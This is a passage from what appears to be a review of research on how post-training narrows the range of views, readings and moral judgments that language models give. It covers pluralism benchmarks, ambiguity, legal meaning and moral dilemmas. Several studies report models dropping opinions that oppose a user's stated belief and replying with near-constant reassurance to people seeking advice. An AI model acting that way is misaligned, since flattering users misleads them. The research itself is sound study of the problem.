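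Some of those groups were tiny, but the main score gives a group of one person the same weight as a group of fifty. About 60 people answered each question, and on the question about gay conversion the algorithm found 13 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two groups, but they contained 82% of the participants. Other models covered up to five, and each extra group added less than two percentage points, or about one person.

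Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also report a score that weights each group by its size, which averaged 0.48. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. So the models often failed to satisfy even the largest group, not just people with fringe opinions. This may be because people who share an opinion can still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

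The ranking of models also depended on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last. On the other 45, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last.

For seven of the models, earlier research had measured how slanted people found their answers to the same 15 political questions. Models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, which could easily be chance with only seven models. An answer can seem neutral because it gives one bland, centrist view, which leaves most groups unrepresented.

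### Replacing the participants with a model

Repeating a study of this size for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the participants' ratings. They gave it what each participant had written and that person's ratings of other answers to the same question. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for averaging the participant's other ratings, so the model improved individual predictions only slightly.

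For whole models, the rank correlation between human and predicted scores is much higher, at 0.88, but that figure comes from replacing the human ratings of one model at a time and keeping those of the other seven. Ranking all eight models by the paper's predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks seventh on human ratings and first on predicted scores. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The automated version may be useful for screening out weak candidates during development, but it can't yet determine which of two models is more pluralistic.

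The eight models came out in 2025 or shortly before. An automated judge later scored newer models, also from 2025, on the political questions only. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini. The project's website still listed only the original eight models in June 2026. The scores provide no evidence that newer models cover more views, though the judge's errors are large enough that a modest improvement could go undetected.

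The definition of coverage matters at least as much as the choice of model. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapts the OvertonBench score to medical dilemmas and counts a value as covered if the model mentions it before recommending a treatment. Average coverage by that standard was 0.86, yet the models' recommendations hardly varied. Mentioning a value is much easier than satisfying the people who hold it, and a model can mention every value and still favor the same side each time.

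### Claims from real discussions

OvertonBench uses people's ratings of answers. PluralEval, developed by Mundada and colleagues, instead uses opinions from about 1,200 existing Reddit threads, including some about economics, politics and whether someone behaved badly in a personal dispute. A program breaks the comments into single claims, groups claims that express the same opinion, and writes a summary of each group. A language model then checks which of these opinions an answer contains.

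In the main experiment, the researchers asked models for a set number of opinions that people might hold about a situation. When the prompt also stated the user's belief, the answers covered fewer of the opinions in the Reddit thread, and coverage fell most for opinions that opposed the user's. In another test, GPT-4.1 had to pick which of two opinions had more votes on Reddit, and its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a belief.

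These requests were for a range of opinions, so the narrowing was a fault. The narrowing also means that neutral prompts can overstate the variety people get in practice, since people often reveal their views when they ask a question.

One peer reviewer objected that nobody had shown that people perceive greater pluralism where PluralEval scores are higher. Mundada and colleagues replied that a person would have to know all the opinions in a thread to judge this, which is hard to arrange. OvertonBench avoids the problem by asking people only about their own view. Another reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the viewpoints its data collection uncovers, so its makers should name the population it draws on.

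### When wording varies and content doesn't

Wording and content can change independently. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, the stories became more varied only in wording. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) found that preference tuning made sentence structure less varied but preserved variety in meaning. In both cases, a researcher who measured only form would have drawn the wrong conclusion about content.

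General measures of vocabulary can also miss the repetition of specific words. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines 20,000 stories from four models and finds that 11 words turn up in 88.3% of them, including the names Elias and Mara and references to lighthouses and clockmakers. Two such stories could differ in every other word, so a count of distinct words might still be high.

Measures of meaning have a similar weakness. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) observes that stories can differ in their details but follow the same course. One story might be about a lighthouse keeper and another about a violinist, but both could open with a lonely character, introduce a setback halfway through and end in quiet acceptance. Their embeddings would probably be far apart because their subjects differ.

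*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes two ways to directly compare the courses a story takes when a model finishes it many times. The first compares where the turning points fall. The second scores how emotionally intense each sentence is and compares the resulting curves.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, applies this idea to training methods meant to preserve diversity. Researchers had mostly judged these methods by variety in wording and distances between embeddings. The paper instead examines stories' emotional arcs and types of opening, and finds that both still became less varied. Its preliminary explanation is that people's preferences implicitly favor certain patterns, and that training exploits and amplifies this tendency.

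A researcher should therefore decide which differences matter before choosing a measure. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier comparisons of base and post-trained models for often using embedding distances without saying which properties of a story were worth preserving. For Frost's poem, a researcher might record which theme an answer names, whether it describes the speaker as sincere, and whether it ends with a moral. Twenty answers could name three different themes but all end by advising the reader to choose boldly.

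## What models do with ambiguous texts

Someone who asks a writer to "drop" the backstory may want it shared or left out. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, the ideal answer acknowledged both possibilities, but models often chose only one. A single answer can't show whether the same model would choose the other meaning next time, or whether a base model would have done better.

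Direct comparisons between a base model and its tuned version are rare. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes one with ambiguous Chinese sentences, and *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) makes one with insurance policies. The comparisons that use poems and stories measure how models write, rather than how they interpret other people's writing. None of these comparisons separates the effect of preference tuning from that of the rest of post-training.

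### Sentences with two meanings

"She saw the child with a telescope" doesn't make clear who has the telescope. Mo and colleagues assembled 2,414 Chinese sentences and phrases with similar structural ambiguities, along with unambiguous ones built the same way. One of the ambiguous phrases can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". They had models translate these texts into English, because a translator often has to pick one meaning.

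Each model translated each sentence 50 times. A classifier trained on GPT-4.1's judgments grouped the translations by meaning, and the researchers computed the entropy of the groups to measure how much each model's own translations varied in meaning.

On the ambiguous sentences, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B had an average entropy of 1.61, equivalent to about five equally common meanings. The tuned version had an average of 0.44, equivalent to about one and a half. Entropy fell sharply in all five pairs of models.

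But it also fell on the unambiguous sentences, from 1.31 to 0.38 for the same pair. That drop was about four fifths as large as the one on ambiguous sentences. Unambiguous sentences have only one meaning, yet the base model's 1.31 is what nearly four equally common meanings would give. Much of its variety was probably mistranslation, or the classifier splitting translations that meant the same thing.

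Mo and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models overconfident, based partly on the finding that the difference in entropy between the two kinds of sentence shrank. But the ratio of the two entropies was slightly higher after tuning in four of the five pairs.

The individual examples are better evidence that tuning removes readings. The table shows how often each model's translations of the phrase about the cat gave each of its two meanings. The remaining translations had another meaning or were too poor to use.

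| Model | Version | "The cat that protects its owner" | "Protect the owner's cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 36% | 46% |
| | Tuned | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 40% | 42% |
| | Tuned | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 4% | 86% |
| | Tuned | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 4% | 86% |
| | Tuned | 0% | 100% |

Two of the base models split almost evenly between the two readings, and tuning removed that split completely. The four tuned models didn't all give the same reading, so someone could get both by asking each model once, but not by asking one model fifty times.

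Tuning also didn't always reinforce the meaning the base model gave most often. Another phrase can mean "fully sealed package" or "all the sealed packages". The base version of Qwen3-14B gave the second meaning 70% of the time, but the tuned version gave the first 96% of the time. These are a few examples the researchers chose as illustrations, so they don't show how common such reversals are.

Base models can miss readings too. A third sentence can mean that someone protects the weak or that the weak do the protecting. None of the four base models gave the second meaning in 50 attempts, probably because people write about protecting the weak far more often.

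Tuning had a mixed effect on translation quality. For Qwen2.5-7B, an automatic scorer rated the tuned model's translations slightly higher on average (0.667 against 0.653), but the base model's best translation in each set of 50 tended to score higher than the tuned model's best (0.770 against 0.734).

When asked directly whether a phrase was ambiguous, the tuned models did little better than guessing. Given a phrase that can mean either "all the damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", Qwen3-32B wrote out both readings, dismissed one as less likely, and answered that the phrase was unambiguous.

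### The ordinary meaning of legal terms

American judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. In one insurance case, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* recounts how Judge Kevin Newsom tried asking AI models after dictionaries didn't settle the matter. He later argued that models learn from such a wide range of writing that they can usefully predict how ordinary people use words.

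If he is right, a model should be confident where people agree and divided where they don't. Purushothama and colleagues tested this with 138 insurance scenarios. In an earlier study, about 30 people had judged whether the policy covered the loss in each one. The researchers put the same question to 15 models, including six pairs of base and tuned versions, and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They compared how divided each model was with how divided the people were.

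The base version of Llama 70B gave "covered" a probability between 0.21 and 0.48 in every scenario. It was about equally unsure of every case, so a judge couldn't use its probabilities to identify the contested ones, even though they may seem to show openness to both readings. Tuning made this model both more decisive and more representative of how people divided. Its probabilities then ranged from 0.02 to 0.85, and they accounted for 52% of the variation between scenarios in people's responses, up from 25%.

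Smaller models gained less or nothing. Tuning raised the figure in three of the other five pairs, all with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, but never above 20%. All of these figures are best cases, because they use the question wording that worked best for each model.

Tuning also shifted the verdicts, in no consistent direction. In 84 of the 138 scenarios, most people judged the loss covered. Llama 8B's "covered" verdicts fell from 80 to none after tuning, while Gemma 7B's rose from 39 to 131. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in Lawfare that private interests inevitably shape these models, which makes them unreliable arbiters of language. Meta and Google presumably weren't thinking about insurance during tuning, so the results suggest that a developer could change a model's judgments of ordinary meaning without trying to.

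The researchers also asked each question in nine ways, for example by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or by adding a "not". In 2,061 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the verdict changed at least once. This variation within a model isn't interpretive diversity, because the policy and the loss stayed the same and rephrasing the question gave no reason to read the policy differently.

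GPT-4 matched people's judgments best, but it still made some strange ones. In one scenario, an artist fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, and the tub cracks and leaks. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, while GPT-4 overwhelmingly favored the answer "covered".

### Models applying written principles

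Developers also have models interpret written principles during training, as in Constitutional AI. Such principles can't settle how they should be interpreted, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing them with decisions about particular cases made by people from varied cultural backgrounds.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much judgments of compliance with a rule depend on which model makes them. Five tuned models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two, in more than 85%. One of those two requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

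This is variation between models, and the measure makes it look large. If each of five models independently departed from the usual verdict only 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in half of all cases. Some of the rules also fit ordinary conversations badly. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, one model might decide that a reply about formulas breaks the rule because it expresses no desire to benefit humanity, while another might decide that it complies because it does nothing contrary to that desire. The models could then be disagreeing about whether the rule applies at all, rather than about what benefits humanity.

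He et al. treat the disagreement as a problem to reduce. They gave every model judge the same interpretive strategy, such as reading the rule narrowly or according to its broad purpose, and found that this usually brought the verdicts closer together. Gur-Arieh et al. object that this treats disagreement as noise, when it may mean that a rule has several defensible readings. One way to test their objection is to check whether models disagree about the same cases as people do. He et al. had no human judges, but a later study of political texts did.

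### Texts that divide people also divide models

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated the labeling from 14 political science studies. For each study, three human coders and 13 tuned models read the same 100 texts and answered the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a text contained moral rhetoric. The coders were the researchers themselves, and they didn't discuss difficult cases.

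The researchers called a text clear if two of the coders agreed about it and ambiguous if they didn't, then compared each model with the third coder. They repeated this with each coder as the third. Flipping a coin would match the third coder 50% of the time. In the seven studies where the coders were more consistent, the models agreed with the third coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, they agreed on about 81% of clear texts and 65% of ambiguous ones.

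The models' answers also differed more on texts that split the coders. The researchers measured this with 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering "yes". The measure is 0 when all the models give the same answer and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. In the more consistent studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. For comparison, an 11–2 split among 13 models gives about 0.26.

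These results are evidence against the simplest explanation of collapse, that post-training teaches every model the same default reading. If it did, the models should agree about ambiguous texts as often as about clear ones. The results also partly support Gur-Arieh and colleagues, since disagreement between models was a sign that a text was open to more than one reading.

But models can disagree with each other even if each has collapsed to a single reading. The four tuned Qwen models disagreed about the cat, although none varied its own answer. Nakamura and colleagues found some evidence of variation within models. For most models, small changes to the prompt altered the label more often on texts that divided the coders. Repeated runs of one model could also reveal ambiguity, though less reliably for some models than for others. Since the study included no base models, it can't show whether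 the models varied more before tuning.

Some of the ambiguity was also in the instructions. For one study, the researchers rewrote the coding rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and most of the recent models also moved closer to the coders. A researcher who finds that models disagree about a text should therefore check that the question is clear before concluding that the text has several readings.

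### Writing stories and interpreting them

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared 28 models with *New Yorker* fiction writers and workshop writers. Each model received a story up to some point and wrote a continuation the same length as the writer's next sentence. Sui then used that model's probabilities to score how surprising each version was. The writers' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the models'. The ratio was about 2.1 to 2.3 for base models and reached 3.9 after tuning, though tuning barely changed it for Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Small.

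Part of this gap is automatic, because a model tends to give higher probabilities to text sampled from itself. Sui therefore relies mainly on a second measure, which is how much the story so far raises the probability of the next sentence. By that measure, the models' sentences still followed more predictably from the story than the authors' did, but the effect of tuning was less consistent. On the *New Yorker* stories, tuning widened the gap in seven of eleven pairs of models and narrowed it in three.

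*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports a similar result from a smaller test of poetry. People compared four-line poems about subjects such as coffee and sleep, and judged a base model's poems the most original and tuned models' poems the most pleasant.

Both studies concern variation within a model's writing. Sui draws on literary theory to argue that uncertainty leaves gaps for readers to interpret, so predictable stories may well support fewer readings. But nobody in the study interpreted the stories. A model could also write predictable fiction and still explain three ways to understand the green light in *The Great Gatsby*.

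Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, studied interpretation directly by asking for the moral of a story. Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper could teach that hard work pays off, or that those with plenty should share. The researchers took plot summaries of 14 novels from different countries, translated each into 14 languages, and collected three morals per story in each language from local readers, for a total of 588. They also asked seven models to answer as a native speaker from each country.

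The morals GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave were closer to a typical person's moral than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. Both models seem to give a central reading that many people partly share. But their morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

This compares variation between people with variation in one model's answers to different prompts, so it is closer to a test of steerability than of repeated sampling. It also doesn't show that the models erased large cultural differences. People who shared a language wrote morals only slightly more alike than people who didn't (a similarity of about 0.43 against 0.42), so most of the human variety was between individuals. The researchers had also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they resembled the models'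 morals and might be AI-written. That could exaggerate the difference between people and models, though the main pattern held when they put those morals back.

Readers nevertheless preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition that Wu and Piper tested. Polished wording and the models' tendency to express widely shared values, such as security and benevolence, may each explain part of this. The preference doesn't show that readers want less variety, because each reader chose between two morals for one story and didn't see how similar the model's morals were across languages. Like the other studies of interpretation outside translation and insurance, this one didn't include a base model for comparison.

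*Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, to propose that people treat a model's output as a possible reading instead of a settled meaning. It suggests "contrastive outputs", in which a model gives several labeled interpretations side by side. For Frost's "The Road Not Taken", an answer might set the sincere reading beside the ironic one and quote the lines that support each. Razeghi would judge such answers partly on whether they preserve ambiguity and let readers trace each claim to the text. The paper reports no experiments, but *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) shows that training can teach models to list interpretations of ambiguous requests.

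An experiment on poetry suggests that readers may not use all the interpretations they are offered. Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, asked 400 people to analyze three poems with zero, one or three AI interpretations. Having one or three improved their analyses, but only having one also increased their pleasure. People offered three interpretations saw one and had to click buttons to see the others, and more than half didn't open them all.

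## What models do with moral dilemmas and contested questions

Readers can check an interpretation of a poem against its words, but they have no such text for checking whether someone was wrong to skip her sister's wedding. Researchers therefore usually compare a model's moral judgments with how people's judgments split. A mismatch may come from post-training, but it may also come from pretraining, the choice of people, or comparing one model with many people.

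### Dilemmas that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, built from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and commenters judge whether it was wrong. One post is about refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school. Because models train on Reddit, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language and dropped any retelling that GPT-4o-mini still recognized as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

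They then asked ten models whether the behavior was acceptable and why, putting each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it. For each dilemma, the distance between people and model is

Δ = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model answers that are "acceptable"|

If 60% of commenters accept the behavior and the model accepts it in 90% of its answers, the distance is 0.30. At temperature 1, average distances ranged from 0.23 for OpenAI's o1 to 0.34 for DBRX Instruct. Distances were small on dilemmas where at least 90% of commenters agreed, and grew as agreement fell. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the distance reached about 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict in nearly every answer to a given dilemma, usually "acceptable".

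Some of this growth is inevitable for any model that always gives the same verdict on a given dilemma. If a model always gave the commenters' majority verdict, its distance would equal the size of the minority, so it would score 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% do. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, so this model would average about 0.25, which is what GPT-4o-mini scored. A rising distance therefore shows that models' verdicts don't divide as people's do, not that models judge hard cases badly. Even a second group of 32 commenters would differ from the first by about 0.10 on an evenly divided dilemma, just by chance.

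Pooling the models by drawing each verdict from a randomly chosen one helped little. The distance was 0.22, so the models mostly leaned the same way. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender didn't help either. Dynamic Moral Profiling, a prompting method covered later, cut the distance to 0.08.

Russo and colleagues used a classifier to find the moral values in people's and models' explanations, and sorted them into 60 groups. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both. But the top ten made up 81.6% of the mentions in models' explanations and only 35.2% in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the mentions in models' explanations and 5.5% in people's.

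The gap within a single dilemma is smaller. The mean entropy of the values was 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people, where 1 is the most even spread possible. If that maximum is an even spread over all 60 values, these figures correspond to roughly 7 and 10 equally common values per dilemma.

The study included no base model, so its results can't show whether training removed the missing variety or the models never had it. The comparison with people also has limits. The people are Reddit commenters, who may not judge as the wider public does, and they read the original posts, while the models read retellings that may have lost details that swayed people. The study also compares one model with many people. A single commenter who judged the same dilemma 32 times would probably give the same verdict almost every time and mention the same few values, and nobody would say her views had collapsed.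 Still, it may be reasonable to hold a model that advises millions of people to a higher standard than one commenter.

The gap also appears with a better sample of people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of US adults, using a psychological theory that sorts moral judgments by the concerns behind them, such as loyalty. Most models gave more weight than people did to the concerns typical of liberals and less to those typical of conservatives. For every major developer, more capable models were further from the human average. That result concerns the average judgment rather than the spread of judgments, and the study couldn't determine which stage of training caused it.

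Newer models also seem to be more settled in their judgments. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 tuned models 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would bring some benefit. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. Each model answered each dilemma 60 times. For 19 of the 22, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 0.5, and newer releases from most developers kept the rule more reliably than older ones. A 2023 study with the same kind of dilemma had found models closer to an even split.

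But most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule when the researchers spelled out the benefit of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims members of the agent's family. This shows that a model with a strong default can still take circumstances into account, though it isn't interpretive diversity, because the situation itself changed.

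### Several moral rankings in one model

A model can be inconsistent in ways that suggest it has more than one moral outlook. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models which of two characters a runaway car should sacrifice. The 50 characters came from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected human answers to similar dilemmas. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and in both orders.

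The models' choices sometimes didn't fit any single ranking of whom to save. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across the models, such inconsistencies were too large to be random noise around one ranking, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

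Chawla and colleagues borrowed an explanation from voting theory. Majority votes can go in circles even if every voter is consistent, because different voters have different rankings. In the same way, a model might draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself. The probability that it picks character i over character j is then

p = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Here πₖ is the weight of ranking k, θᵢₖ is character i's score in ranking k, and αₖ is the chance of choosing at random. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The weights give an effective number of rankings, calculated in the same way as the effective number of readings.

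| Who chose | Effective rankings, moral dilemmas | Effective rankings, city populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| People | 2.57 | not tested |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

People's choices split into three rankings of whom to protect. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4 had only one ranking, which resembled the largest human one (a correlation of 0.68). Russo and colleagues describe this kind of narrowing, but most of the other models didn't show it.

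Gemma 4's narrowness on moral dilemmas also didn't extend to every subject. When the models judged which of two jokes was funnier, Gemma 4's effective number of rankings was 3.12. The older Gemma 3 had an effective number of only one for jokes but nearly two for moral dilemmas. A researcher who tested either model on only one subject would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other subject.

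More rankings don't necessarily mean more moral views. When the models compared the populations of American cities, where only one ranking is correct, Olmo 3 still had nearly five. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", and it could also explain some of the variety in the moral rankings. The highest figures are also rough, because the method allowed at most five rankings and became unreliable at five in tests on artificial data. The formula also assumes that the model picks a ranking afresh for each comparison, so a ranking may not match any outlook a user would recognize over a whole conversation.

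### Open questions from real users

Most contested questions aren't posed as a choice between two options. Jiang and colleagues found 26,070 questions with many good answers in logs of real chatbot conversations, and 22.6% of these were analytical or interpretive. They put 100 of the open-ended questions to more than 70 models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models sometimes gave identical answers, as when two versions of Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth.

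The original study describes its models' metaphors for time as forming two groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had found mostly rivers in their own sample, also re-examined answers from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90.2% of those answers and weaving in only 3.3%, alongside many rarer comparisons. The answers were therefore more concentrated on one idea than the original description implied, but they also included more alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which makes it an unusually favorable example for showing how similar the answers are.

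A more basic problem is that Jiang and colleagues didn't collect any human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might be just as repetitive as the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that most of the answers they paid for were AI-written, and they didn't use them.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) uses web search as an outside comparison. The researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall. A program broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that implied each other. The researchers then trimmed the samples, so that a model with many rare claims wouldn't be at a disadvantage, and calculated the effective number of distinct claims.

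Every model made less varied claims than the first 40 Google results for the topic. GPT-5 came closest, with an effective 2,621 claims compared with 3,110 for search. But newer releases made more varied claims than older ones in every model family except Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are steadily becoming more uniform. Giving models search results to draw on raised the number of distinct claims by about 70% on average. Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones.

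However, this count measures the variety of claims rather than readings, so adding the date of a treaty to an essay raises it as much as adding a new argument against nuclear weapons. The count also includes false claims, so some of the smaller models' extra variety may be error. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) counts only valid answers and explanations, and still finds that leading models often return to a small, standard set.

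Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models' answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries, and the local ones more for none. A reader who asks in English about another country's history is therefore more likely to get the account that English speakers give of it.

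### Advice that always reassures

People who ask for advice may need comfort, a challenge or practical help, depending on their situation. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, compared highly rated Reddit replies with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in 1,280 situations. A language model sorted every reply into one of five approaches:

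- A Healer comforts the person and supports her own judgment.
- A Stoic challenges her constructively.
- A Technician gives neutral, practical steps.
- An Enabler comforts her but bypasses her judgment or accepts doubtful claims.
- A Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

The three models replied as Healers 91.3% to 99.8% of the time, compared with 46.2% for people. The effective number of approaches was between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for people. Kumar and colleagues call this persona collapse. It is a form of default collapse, but it differs from the repetition that Jiang and colleagues measured because each reply answers a different person's problem. A model could show persona collapse and still give varied answers to any one question, or it could give similar answers to one question without showing persona collapse.

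The size of the gap depends on which model sorts the replies. GPT-5.4-nano produced the figures above, and it matched a researcher's labels only 46.8% of the time on the dimension that separates Healers from Enablers and Stoics from Doomers. When Gemma 4 31B sorted the same replies, the models' Healer share fell to between 55.4% and 78.8%, and the human share fell to 13.8%. Models still relied on reassurance far more than people did, but their replies no longer looked nearly uniform.

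Much of the variety among people came from bad advice. GPT-5.4-nano labeled 41% of the human replies as Enablers or Doomers. Among the constructive replies alone, the effective number of approaches was 1.9 for people and between 1.0 and 1.2 for the models, which is still a real gap but much smaller than the one in the headline figures. A model trained to imitate the human replies became about as varied as people, but raters ranked it above the original in only about a quarter of cases.

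### Whose opinions models reflect

Opinion surveys draw on a more carefully chosen population than Reddit does. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), an early survey-based study by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, measured how well models represented the views of different demographic groups. The models it tested are now several generations old.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) uses the World Values Survey to rank 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers match those of the tuned model Olmo 3.1 32B. The paper shows that the result depends on how the model's answers are measured. A researcher can ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option, or look at the probabilities it assigns to the options when it answers for itself. The stated percentages matched the shape of human opinion, while the probabilities reflected what the model would actually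 say.

A model might correctly state that a country is split 60/40 over a moral question and still give the majority answer every time someone asks. It would score well on a survey of what it knows about people's opinions, but its answers would show users no diversity of interpretation.

The language of a question can also affect which opinion a model gives. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) had six leading models rate the acceptability of acts such as bribery and tax evasion in nine languages. In one study, the questions named the problem directly, and the ratings differed no more between languages than they did for ordinary personal dilemmas. In another, some questions described the situation without naming the problem, and their ratings differed significantly more between languages than those for the personal dilemmas. Powdthavee suggests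 that training teaches models a uniform response to words like "bribe", which hides differences they learned from text in each language. But the difference between the two kinds of wording was not statistically significant when compared directly, and the paper didn't test this explanation on base models.

### Which findings implicate post-training

Kumar and colleagues also compared the advice of Olmo 3 7B before and after post-training, using 1,652 situations and three language models as judges.

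| Judge | Healer share, base | Healer share, final | Effective approaches, base | Effective approaches, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.9% | 74.0% | 3.73 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.4% | 37.2% | 2.48 | 3.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 5.5% | 40.3% | 2.72 | 3.05 |

Post-training made the model more reassuring by all three judges' labels, but it made the advice less varied only by GPT-5.4-nano's. The other two judges labeled most of the base model's replies as Enabler, so the spread became more even when training turned some of them into Healers. The safest conclusion is that post-training changed the model's default approach, and that its effect on the number of approaches is unknown. Preference tuning can't account for the whole shift, because every judge's labels show that the Healer share had already risen by about 20 points or more after supervised fine-tuning. The base model also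 received its questions in a different format, which may explain part of the difference.

Two other studies compare base and tuned models on moral or political material. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of seven pairs. The base models already distinguished the main types of moral concern, and post-training altered those distinctions in ways that varied by model family. This suggests that tuned models' moral concepts originate before post-training, but it doesn't show how often the models act on each concern. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which uses survey data from the Pew Research Center, argues that base and post-trained models have different strengths, and that base models are better suited to simulations that generate text in respondents' voices.

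*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes close to testing the effect of post-training, but it compares two kinds of tuned Olmo model with each other, not with an untuned model. The gap between what the model said people should do and what it predicted they would do depended on which kind was used. The paper's conclusion that post-training "may contribute to prescriptive bias" is appropriately cautious.

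The table sorts the evidence by the comparison behind it. Only the findings in its first row bear directly on post-training.

| Comparison | Findings |
|---|---|
| Base and tuned versions of a model | More reassuring advice, with disputed effects on variety (Kumar and colleagues); altered moral distinctions (*Tracing Moral Foundations*); different strengths in simulating opinion (*Emulate or Estimate?*) |
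| Tuned models with each other | Firmer rule-keeping in newer models (Sauter and Schirmer); more varied claims in newer models (Wright and colleagues); similar answers within and between models (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Tuned models with people or web pages | Narrower verdicts and values (Russo and colleagues); one moral ranking in Gemma 4 but several in other models (Chawla and colleagues); less varied claims than search (Wright and colleagues); near-constant reassurance in leading models (Kumar and colleagues) |

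## Finding the training stage at which variety is lost

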